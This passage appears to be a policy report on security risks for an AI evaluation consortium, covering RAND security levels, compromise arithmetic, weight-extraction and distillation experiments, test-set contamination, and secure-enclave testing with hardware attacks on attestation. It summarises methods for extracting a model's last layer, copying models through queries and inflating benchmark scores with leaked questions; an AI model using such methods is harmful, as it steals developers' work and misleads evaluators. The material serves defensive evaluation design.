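| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

At level 2, an organization keeps weights only on servers and logs every sensitive use of them. Level 3 adds an insider-threat program, regular attempts by hired experts to break in, and the measures in SP 800-171, NIST's standard for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. It also limits staff to accessing the weights through software designed to make copying difficult.

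RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. Work on them has since begun. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for security level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants that is working on a technical roadmap and a standard. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach that level and expects AI to make attackers with modest resources increasingly capable. If so, RAND's 2024 cost figures will overstate the difficulty of some attacks.

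Frontier companies are some way from level 5. One newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, estimates that they are at roughly level 3, though it does not base this on an inspection. If a developer at level 3 sends its weights to a member at level 1, the model is protected only at level 1, because a thief can steal the member's copy. RAND lists targeting less secure copies as a method of attack, and it advises keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. By RAND's standards, letting consortium members download a closed model would be a serious mistake unless each member's security was close to the developer's.

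RAND's 2026 update, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to results and know-how. It draws on consultations with 20 experts and identifies 44 methods of attack on the techniques that make AI models better or cheaper. A useful technique may fit into a few sentences, so someone can give it away in a phone call or at a party. The same is often true of an evaluation result. Guarding a server would not stop a researcher from repeating a finding such as "The model refuses this request in English but answers it in another language."

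Experts in that study judged that even the weakest attackers could use methods such as finding exposed passwords, taking advantage of badly configured systems, tricking staff and exploiting former employees. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommended compartmentalization, which means each person sees only what their work requires. In the consortium, a draft about chemical weapons would go only to the few members working on it.

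### How much the experts can tell us

RAND found that experts disagreed little about ordinary attacks, such as stolen credentials and software flaws, and much more about bribery, supply chains and physical break-ins. They also agreed more about weak attackers than about states. Expert agreement therefore supports the advice to close old accounts more strongly than it supports any estimate of whether a foreign intelligence service would plant an employee at a member organization.

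Professional background also influenced the answers. In the 2026 study, some cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproof rooms and electronic shielding were worth the money, while most participants from the intelligence community considered them essential. Only one of the 20 participants specialized in AI research, and a different mix of experts might have produced different priorities.

All three assessments recommend restricting access, partly on the basis of the same argument. Hurel and colleagues cite RAND's 2024 report for the danger of stolen weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the report's attacker classes.

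RAND warns that known incidents understate the threat because most operations by well-resourced states never become public. This is plausible, and several of RAND's interviewees had worked in national security, but such secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the estimates against a full record. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical, and they want evaluators and developers to collect data on which attacks occur and which controls work.

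Experts can help a consortium decide where to look first by explaining, for example, how write access makes tampering possible or why an old login is dangerous. However, they cannot determine from judgment alone the yearly chance that a member loses a file, or whether session logs would halve it.

### How risk grows with membership

The effect of numbers can still be worked out for an assumed level of risk. Suppose each member with access has the same chance, p, of being compromised in a year, whether by its own fault or an attacker's. Its chance of staying safe is 1 − p. If the members' fortunes are independent, the chance that all n of them stay safe is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one compromise is:

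1 − (1 − p)^n

| Members with access | If each has a 1% yearly chance | If each has a 0.1% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10% | about 1% |
| 190 | about 85% | about 17% |
| 280 | about 94% | about 24% |

The largest group matches the membership NIST reported in May 2026, and 190 is roughly the length of NIST's October list. The yearly chances are invented because no one has measured them for the consortium. RAND similarly notes that its scores describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises when many attackers try.

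Members of a consortium add to this risk only if they have access to a model. If 280 organizations join but only ten have access, only those ten count. The risk also grows the longer members keep their copies. If ten members each keep a copy for five years, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised per year, the chance of at least one compromise is about 40%. A deadline for deleting copies therefore reduces the risk, as does giving fewer members access.

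The calculation assumes that each member's risk of compromise is independent of the others'. In practice, many members use the same cloud companies and software, and a single flaw could expose dozens of them. In the extreme case where all 280 depend on one system with a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of any compromise falls from 94% to 1%, but a failure would compromise every member at once. The expected number of compromised members is 2.8 a year in both cases.

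Attackers can also raise the risk. A thief who fails to get into a bank may try a small nonprofit next, and keep going until an attack succeeds. Hardly anyone would attack a university for a template describing datasets, but it would be a much more attractive target if it held a copy of an unreleased model. A member's yearly chance of a breach could therefore rise as soon as it receives access.

Members also differ widely in how well they protect themselves. If 20 members with weak security each have a 5% yearly chance of compromise, and the other 260 each have a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is about 72%. Without the weak 20, the chance falls to about 23%. A consortium could get much of the benefit of a far smaller membership by improving the security of its weakest members or keeping sensitive material away from them.

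The 94% is the chance that at least one member will be compromised. A compromise does not always lead to a loss, and its severity depends on what that member held, since members do not have equal access. An intruder may find only draft results in one member's email, but a full set of weights on another's server.

### Hostile, careless and hacked members

Vetting works better against an organization that joins with bad intentions than against someone who turns hostile later. The attack methods RAND lists include bribery and extortion, either of which could begin a year after an employee passed every check.

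A commercial rival is even harder to deal with. An American laboratory owned by Americans would pass any test of foreign control, yet it might gain more from distilling a competitor's model than most foreign members would. The developer would have to rely on limiting queries and watching for members that send far more than their tests require.

Background checks offer even less protection against carelessness. An honest researcher can leave a transcript in an open folder or describe a weakness in too much detail at a conference. A skilled intruder can also steal passwords from a loyal, careful member and then appear in the developer's logs as a trusted partner.

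As a rough calculation, suppose each member has a 1% yearly chance of compromise, with 0.2 points coming from hostility and 0.8 from carelessness or hacking. Perfect vetting of all 280 members would remove only the risk from hostility, lowering the yearly chance of at least one compromise from 94% to about 89%. If the shares were reversed, it would fall to about 43%. Limiting access to ten members, without vetting, would lower it to about 10% in either case. Vetting could therefore protect as much as a short access list only if it were very good and hostile members were a large part of the problem.

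Assessing how a member protects its computers would catch some organizations that a background check misses. Hurel and colleagues recommend such an assessment before an evaluator gets access. NIST has not said whether its screening of consortium members includes one.

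## Experiments on what limited access gives away

Hurel and colleagues used expert judgment to rate query access as a medium risk for model theft. Experiments can check part of that judgment. Some researchers have tried to copy commercial models through their interfaces, and others have deliberately put test questions into training data to measure how much scores rise. There is much less evidence on what happens after someone reveals a model's weaknesses.

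### Recovering part of a commercial model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could recover some of a commercial model's weights by querying it. The attack targets the last layer, which turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. If the list has 2,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000, the scores can vary in only 2,000 independent ways. An attacker who collects enough sets of scores can work out that number, which is the model's width and a rough guide to its overall size. With more sets, the attacker can recover the layer itself.

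The attack found the width of ada, a small OpenAI model, for about $1 with fewer than 2 million queries, and recovered the whole layer for about $4 with fewer than 20 million. The recovered layer was nearly identical to the real one, apart from a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the model's answers. For one version of GPT-3.5, a much more widely used model, the researchers found the width for about $800. They estimated that extracting the layer would cost about $8,000, but did not do it, to protect the weights.

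OpenAI had given permission for the work. It confirmed that the widths were right and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers also warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The attack recovered a model's last layer but did not produce a working copy. The researchers saw no obvious way to get past that layer and no immediate practical use for it. The experiment matters to a consortium mainly because its cheapest version combined log-probabilities, which grey-box evaluators may see, with a setting that lets users make chosen words more likely. A developer that switched both back on for a consortium member could reopen the weakness.

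OpenAI had agreed to the experiment, so nobody tried to stop it. If a developer limited a member to 10,000 queries a day, the member would need about five and a half years to make 20 million queries, and the developer's staff would have plenty of time to ask what the member was doing.

### How much ability distillation transfers

Distillation needs far fewer queries. Researchers call the model being copied the "teacher" and the model trained on its answers the "student".

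One of the clearest demonstrations is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), although its aim was to find a simple way to make an open model better at reasoning, not to study theft. The researchers sent about 59,000 questions to a Google Gemini model that displayed its reasoning, then trained the open model on only 1,000 of the results. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the open model went from 8 correct answers to 15, or 17 when the researchers made it think for longer, compared with 18 for Gemini.

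Using all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than using the chosen 1,000, while using 1,000 picked at random was much worse. The number of answers a member keeps is therefore a poor measure of how much it has learned from them.

Many commercial models now show users only a summary of their reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether hiding the full reasoning prevents copying. They trained one model to write plausible reasoning from the answers and summaries of the model being copied (the teacher), and then trained student models on that invented reasoning. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and 10,000 queries to it cost $173. The table gives their results for 15,000 queries on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench, a harder set that also covers physics and chemistry.

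| Experiment | Queries | Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | about 59,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 | MATH500 | 71.2% | 80.8% | 91.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 | JEEBench | 28.3% | 44.5% | 85.1% |

The student closed nearly half of the gap to its teacher on the first of Zhang and colleagues' tests and a little over a quarter on the second. But with 5,000 queries, the student did worse on MATH500 than before training, and 10,000 queries brought no improvement in coding. Training directly on the answers and summaries, without the invented reasoning, cut its MATH500 score to 19.8%.

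The same study also shows that copying a closed model gains little when an open model is about as good. Zhang and colleagues trained the same student on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests. The student scored 43.7% on JEEBench, the same as it had with 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini. When the researchers had only a much weaker open model to work with, querying GPT-5.4 mini raised the student's score from 19.7% to 31.6%. A consortium member would probably gain most from copying a model well ahead of any public one, which is also the kind that a developer would most want to protect.

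Two other experiments found more modest transfers. In *Caliber* (2026), three students gained between 3 and 7 points through distillation from an undefended model that returned scores with its answers. When the researchers deliberately made those scores less accurate, the two stronger students gained nothing from 12,042 queries. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a student that could consult a teacher while training on long tasks. When later tested without the teacher, the student averaged 59.8, compared with 52.1 for a version that had learned from its own successes instead.

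These query counts are a problem for a consortium because honest testing involves similar numbers. MATH, a common mathematics test, has 5,000 problems, so an evaluator that ran it twice would collect 10,000 answers. A query limit low enough to prevent distillation might also prevent the evaluation. A member could also get training material without sending any queries if it received another member's full transcripts, and the developer would see nothing unusual in its logs.

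Laboratory tests understate what a determined copier could do. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that researchers usually test defenses against someone who asks each question once and trains a student model on the unedited answers. Against one defense, cleaning up the answers before training made the student significantly more accurate. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, let their students concentrate on the most useful answers, which raised accuracy against leading defenses by roughly 50%. A real copier would probably also then use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that tests that stop before that stage give a false sense of security.

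But the tests also leave out most of a provider's protections. Libon and colleagues list rate limits, monitoring for coordinated accounts, and terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, for example, describes using network addresses and request data to trace reported campaigns to particular laboratories. Monitoring should be easier in a consortium, because the developer would know which member held each account. Legal deterrence could be weaker, however, because the NIST consortium's 2023 template overrides the contributor's own license terms.

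It is also hard to say how much a leading laboratory would gain. The student models in these experiments were mostly small and the tests mostly in mathematics, where a few thousand good examples can help a lot. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that even 150,000 exchanges barely count at the scale of training a major model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on frontier models' output helps but considers its importance oversold. If both are right, the experiments are better evidence of what a university or a small company could gain than of what a rival at the frontier could.

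### How far leaked questions raise scores

To find out whether a model has memorized a test, researchers usually write a new test of the same kind and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop.

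Test questions often end up in training data even when nobody intends it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large collection of web text used for training and found contamination in 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test that nearly every developer has used. Finding a question in the training data does not show how much it raised a model's score, so some researchers leak tests deliberately to measure the effect.

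Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small models from scratch, adding between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test to their training data. Up to about ten copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. The models had still learned no mathematics. When the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers, scores fell to nearly zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

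Someone who wanted to cheat would need fewer copies. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a larger model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies each of six tests. It averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for a model fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples and 61.2% for one fine-tuned on 1.2 million. A few small files of leaked questions therefore produced more than half the improvement that came from training on 1.2 million ordinary examples.

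The newest evidence suggests the problem is getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) repeated two recent studies and got similar results. In one, researchers had altered 89 familiar programming tasks, for instance by changing a requirement. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These gaps of 13 and 16 points are larger than those in the 2024 arithmetic study, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder, and a developer can tune a model closely to a test without training on its questions.

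The other study checked whether models' output contained grading rules they had never been given. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges specified. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests checked. During ordinary work, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. For anyone running a sequestered test, this is more worrying than a falling score, because it suggests that material meant to stay hidden had reached the training data.

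*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a new experiment on four Chinese base models, which have not yet gone through the later stages of training. After answering a test question, some of them went on to reproduce other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE model reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every reproduced question as wrong.

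| Base model | Original average | With recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The 16.6 points probably overstate how much it gained from reciting, since it could surely have solved some of those questions without having seen them. But the count includes only exact copies, so it misses any question the model had learned in another form.

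Members of a consortium would receive test questions under an agreement, and only those that develop models would have a reason to train on them. Rate limits and account monitoring would not prevent such training, because members would already have the file. Rewording some of the questions is a useful check for memorization, but it would be less decisive with a strong model than it was with Schaeffer and colleagues' small ones. A strong model would still answer many of the reworded questions correctly, so the gap between its scores on the original and reworded questions would be harder to interpret. Keeping the questions hidden from members avoids this problem.

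### Whether revealing weaknesses helps attackers

Few studies seem to have measured whether publishing an AI model's weaknesses leads to more attacks or faster repairs. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have records of when a flaw became public, when the vendor fixed it and when attackers used it.

According to *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), the security company Rapid7 found in 2022 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Most flaws are never widely exploited, and the figure excludes them. Repairs have often been much slower. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) reports that website owners had fixed only about 14% of reported flaws within three months, though they became faster over the years.

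Even partial information can help an attacker. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) examined the Firefox browser's public development records, which contained clues about security fixes that had not yet reached users. In a simulation, an attacker who followed those clues had roughly ten times as many days to exploit a flaw. This result shows an opportunity rather than actual attacks, but it suggests that removing the most sensitive details from a draft evaluation may not be enough if the rest shows where to look.

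More disclosure doesn't always mean more attacks, however. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied 13 large American organizations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The organizations more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change relative to other large firms outside China. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from its earlier rate of 1.4%, but Mosk calls this decline suggestive because so few firms had access.

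Those firms were mostly looking for flaws in their own products and had some control over when to publish, unlike a developer whose model's weaknesses appear in a consortium draft. An AI model may also be harder to repair than a program, where a programmer can often correct the faulty lines. A developer that trains a model to refuse one harmful request may find that the same request still works when reworded.

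Carlini and colleagues provide a rare AI example, and it went well. They told the affected companies first and published after the companies had changed their interfaces. Another group had independently found the same weakness at about the same time, so staying silent would not have kept it secret for long. This is only one case, and the fix was unusually simple because OpenAI and Google could restrict a few features without retraining a model.

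The software studies do not cover the conditions under which consortium members share results. A draft goes to organizations that have signed an agreement, so an outsider would first have to obtain it from one of them. That should slow attackers down, but it is unknown by how much. The studies also do not show whether a developer repairs a model faster when 190 other organizations have read about the problem than when only the evaluator has.

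## Ways to test without handing over the model or the test set

A consortium could avoid many of these risks if its members never received one another's models or test questions. A developer can send its model to a trusted tester that keeps the questions secret. The tester can instead send its questions to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Or the two sides can put the model and the questions into a secure enclave that neither can look inside.

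### Sending the model to a trusted tester

For years, developers have sent NIST their face recognition software, and NIST has tested it on photographs the developers never see. NIST holds both the software and the test, and it publishes the results under each developer's name.

The developer signs a paper agreement and mails it in with business cards attached. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) bars anonymous participation and applications from generic email addresses such as Gmail. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) also requires the organization to have a "non-trivial web presence". The developer then compiles its program from readable source code into machine instructions, encrypts it, and signs it with a digital key registered on the application. NIST checks that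 the program gives the same answers on its own computers as on the developer's, times it, runs the full test and publishes a report.

Compiling hides the source code, but the program includes the trained model, so NIST could in principle run it for other purposes. The developer relies on NIST's written promises to use the program only for the agreed test, to protect it as proprietary information, and not to give it to anyone else without permission.

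Several rules protect the test images. NIST gives developers no training images, and the sample images it supplies for checking the program don't necessarily resemble those in the test. The program may not learn from the test images. It also may not contact any server, since it could use the connection to send the images to its developer. If NIST catches a program trying to connect, it stops all of that organization's tests and deletes its reports.

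NIST lets developers submit a new version only once every four months, partly to save computing time and partly to limit how closely they can tune their programs to the test. A developer that could submit every day could make small changes, keep those that raised its score, and gradually fit its program to pictures the developer had never seen. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a frontier laboratory that tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the best score. Under NIST's rule, 27 attempts would take almost nine years.

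NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) page still listed the four-month limit after an update in April 2025. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), a separate test of face recognition in video, was stricter. It allowed each developer one submission in the first phase and up to two in the second.

The arrangement can handle many algorithms and large test sets. For a 2019 study, NIST ran nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images. By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to NIST's test of whether two photographs show the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. NIST also tests iris recognition software on sequestered data.

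Chinese companies take part on the same terms as everyone else. Biometric Update's *Biometrics companies from China and Russia could be banned from NIST FRVT* reports that a draft Senate bill in 2019 would have shut out companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Biometric Update's *Megvii, Yitu among companies slapped with fresh U.S. sanctions* reports that CloudWalk is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but the company was still near the top of the accuracy rankings in 2026.

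CloudWalk's participation puts other developers' software at little risk, because CloudWalk never receives any of it. The company gets its own score and can read the same public report as everyone else. The main attraction for an open consortium is that only the tester has to be trustworthy. There are still objections to foreign participants, since a good score from NIST can help a company sell surveillance software to a repressive government. Keeping everything in one place also means that a thief who broke into NIST's systems could find many developers' programs along with the images.

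### NIST's new AI tests and DualChem

In July 2026, NIST began using sequestered data to test AI models more broadly. In its AI Technology Evaluation, some participants supply a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and others submit models. NIST runs the models on the data and publishes a leaderboard that names them. Anyone who accepts the program's rules can take part, and NIST hopes to eventually offer hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026).

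The three tests so far cover the control of quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices (641 trials), variants in the human genome (10,000 trials), and the recognition of public-safety emergencies in images (3,000 trials), according to NIST's *AITE Overview*.

According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST will protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy requires the government to protect. However, NIST's road map lists sufficient security for government data of that kind as a goal for the finished program, so an early participant would do well to ask which protections already exist. The program launched with results from one example model, so it is too early to tell whether developers of closed models will send theirs.

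DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October 2026, also has secret questions. Scale, which builds AI tests for government and private clients, developed it under a CRADA with CAISSI. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use.

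| Test | Who keeps the questions or data | What is public | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | NIST | Rules, developers' names, error rates, speed | Test images, submitted programs |
| AI Technology Evaluation | NIST and the data provider | Tasks, number of trials, model names, scores | Datasets, submitted models |
| DualChem | Scale, working with CAISSI | Subjects, number of questions, general results | The questions |

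Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that it was key to use questions that models had never seen. That is easy to ensure for the first test but harder afterward. Outsiders can normally reach a closed model only through its developer's interface, so Scale probably had to send its questions to at least some of the companies it was testing.

### Querying a model that stays with its developer

Most outside tests of closed models go through an interface, so the developer keeps the model. The tester keeps the test and scores the answers, but each question reaches the developer's machines as readable text, so the developer could see every question and answer.

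The usual remedy is a contract in which the developer promises not to record the questions or not to train on them. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that such safeguards have "long kept external test prompts confidential", but Trask and colleagues warn that questions could still enter training data by accident. Google employees wrote or co-wrote both accounts to introduce an alternative, so neither is a neutral assessment of contracts.

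Neither account describes a case in which a no-logging promise failed. Trask and colleagues cite studies of contamination, but a public test can get into training data from the web without anyone breaking an agreement. The risk is real, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it remains after a developer signs a no-logging agreement.

A tester can also treat every question it has already sent as compromised, and keep fresh ones in reserve for when a result matters. MLCommons, a group that produces AI benchmarks, does this for its AILuminate safety test, keeping a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed. Such a reserve gets expensive if experts have to write the questions.

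Contracts are also a weak way to prove which model gave the answers. A developer could recognize an evaluator's account and direct it to a more cautious version than the public uses, and the evaluator might not notice. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) is mainly about secrecy rather than model substitution, but it also criticizes current practice, arguing that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

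Technical solutions are starting to appear. A service on Microsoft's Azure cloud runs a language model inside protected hardware, a form of secure enclave, and publishes which versions of the model, the software and the system prompt it may use. Anthropic has published a design for keeping users' prompts private in a similar way, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A tester that used such a service would have evidence that the approved model was answering and that nobody else could read the questions.

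### How a secure enclave works

Hurel and colleagues describe a standoff in which developers restrict access for security reasons, leaving evaluators without the information they need. An enclave can solve part of this problem. The developer loads its model and the tester loads its questions into the enclave, and the computer's processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The processor creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so the company that owns the computer cannot read what is inside.

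Before uploading anything, each side needs proof of what software will handle the upload. Attestation provides this proof through a signature from the processor. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to make a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine processor.

As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software even slightly. The processor signs a report containing the hashes, and each side compares them with the hashes of the software it agreed to. Each side also sends a fresh random number that must appear in the report, so no one can pass off an old report as new.

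A matching hash means little to someone who doesn't know which software it was computed from. Ideally, all the software is public, and anyone can rebuild it from source and get the same hash. Even then, attestation shows only which code is running. If both sides approve a program that has a hidden flaw or lets an administrator log in from outside, the enclave will still run it.

With OpenMined's PySyft software, a test goes roughly as follows:

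1. The developer and the tester agree on an evaluation, and one of them rents a computer and starts the enclave. The host can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
2. Each side requests the signed hashes and checks them.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange a mock model and mock questions to practice on.
4. Each uploads its confidential material and code.
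5. Each reviews the other's code and approves the run.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

The code review can expose trade secrets, because the code that runs a commercial model may reveal how the developer built the model. The developer can black out the sensitive parts if the software confirms that they call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A tester can hide parts of its scoring method the same way.

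### The enclave pilots

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used stand-ins for anything confidential. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's test.

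Agreeing on the test, approving it and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the model took 71 seconds of that. The pilot showed that two organizations could complete the procedure, but neither had anything to lose if it failed.

Two tests with a proprietary model and confidential prompts followed in 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the AILuminate reserve, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Neither tester could see Google's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI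 model*.

The testers still had to trust Google a good deal. Google's engineers found it too difficult to rebuild the model's software entirely from public components, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. *Double Blind Evals* acknowledges all these gaps and leaves them to future work.

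Google also owned the data center. The case for enclaves usually depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer having no reason to collude against a customer. Here, the cloud company was also the developer AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. A consortium could improve on the pilot by renting the machine from a company with no stake in the result.

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

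### How much an enclave slows a model down

Measurements of the slowdown differ widely. The table shows how much less text a model produced per second with the protection on. The H100 and B200 are Nvidia chips for running AI models, and the B200 is newer.

| Study | Model | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | Language models | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | One H100 | 15% |
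| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | One H100 | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Four B200s | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Eight B200s | about 3% |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that the performance loss shrank when the model handled longer inputs or more of them at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used the same type of Google cloud machine as the Gemini pilot. It reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower, protected machine, while the table gives them relative to the unprotected one. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer on the protected machine.

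The software matters at least as much as the chip. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) got their low figures only after careful configuration, and standard software lost 30% to 40% of its performance. The chips calculated as fast as before, but encrypting the traffic to and between them took time. Each command to a chip took about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up when the software sends a long series of small commands for every word. Bundling the commands removed most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, though they describe their method in unusual detail.

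Even by Wang and colleagues' figures, a test that takes ten hours on an ordinary machine would take about twelve, which is tolerable for most evaluations. On the newer chips, fine-tuning inside an enclave would slow down somewhat more than questioning, since Asad and Grunseid measured a 10% to 13% loss of speed when training on eight of them. Getting lawyers and engineers from two organizations to agree takes longer, and *Double Blind Evals* identifies this as the main bottleneck.

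It is less clear what happens with the very largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100, and Asad and Grunseid used one machine with eight chips. Spreading a model over many machines would create much more encrypted traffic between them. OpenMined also warned in 2024 that the timing of this traffic could reveal details of the model.

### Attacks on enclave hardware

An enclave is only as secure as its processor, and researchers defeated several kinds of enclave in 2025 and 2026. Two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, require someone to fit a small device between a computer's memory and its socket. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the same weakness, which is that when the processor stores the same data twice at the same address, the encrypted versions are identical. An attacker can learn from the repetition.

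*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail extracted a certification key from Intel's enclave technology, which the Gemini pilot used, and revived an older attack on AMD's. A stolen certification key undermines attestation because the thief could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave, and a developer that checked the signature would still send its weights to that computer.

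Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed these products to withstand attacks by someone with physical access to the memory. AMD has introduced defenses against some attacks on memory, but a full fix would require changing the encryption hardware inside the processor.

The vendors' position is fairly reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, since few hackers can walk into a guarded data center and open a server. It is less reassuring when one side of the test owns the data center. In the Gemini pilot, only Google could have reached the memory. There is no sign that it tried to, but the prompts' secrecy depended on Google's restraint as well as on the hardware.

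The physical attacks considerably weaken OpenMined's 2024 argument that either party could host the enclave because nobody needed to trust the host. A consortium should not let a member keep the enclave in its own server room if another member's weights are going into it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the related problem of proving to a remote user which data center a protected machine is running in.

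In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a newer attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone, so guards and locked doors would not have stopped it. An attacker with that secret could probably make a chip with old software look fully updated, so the safest response is not to use the affected processors. The Gemini pilot ran on Intel chips and would not have been vulnerable to this attack.

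### Choosing an arrangement

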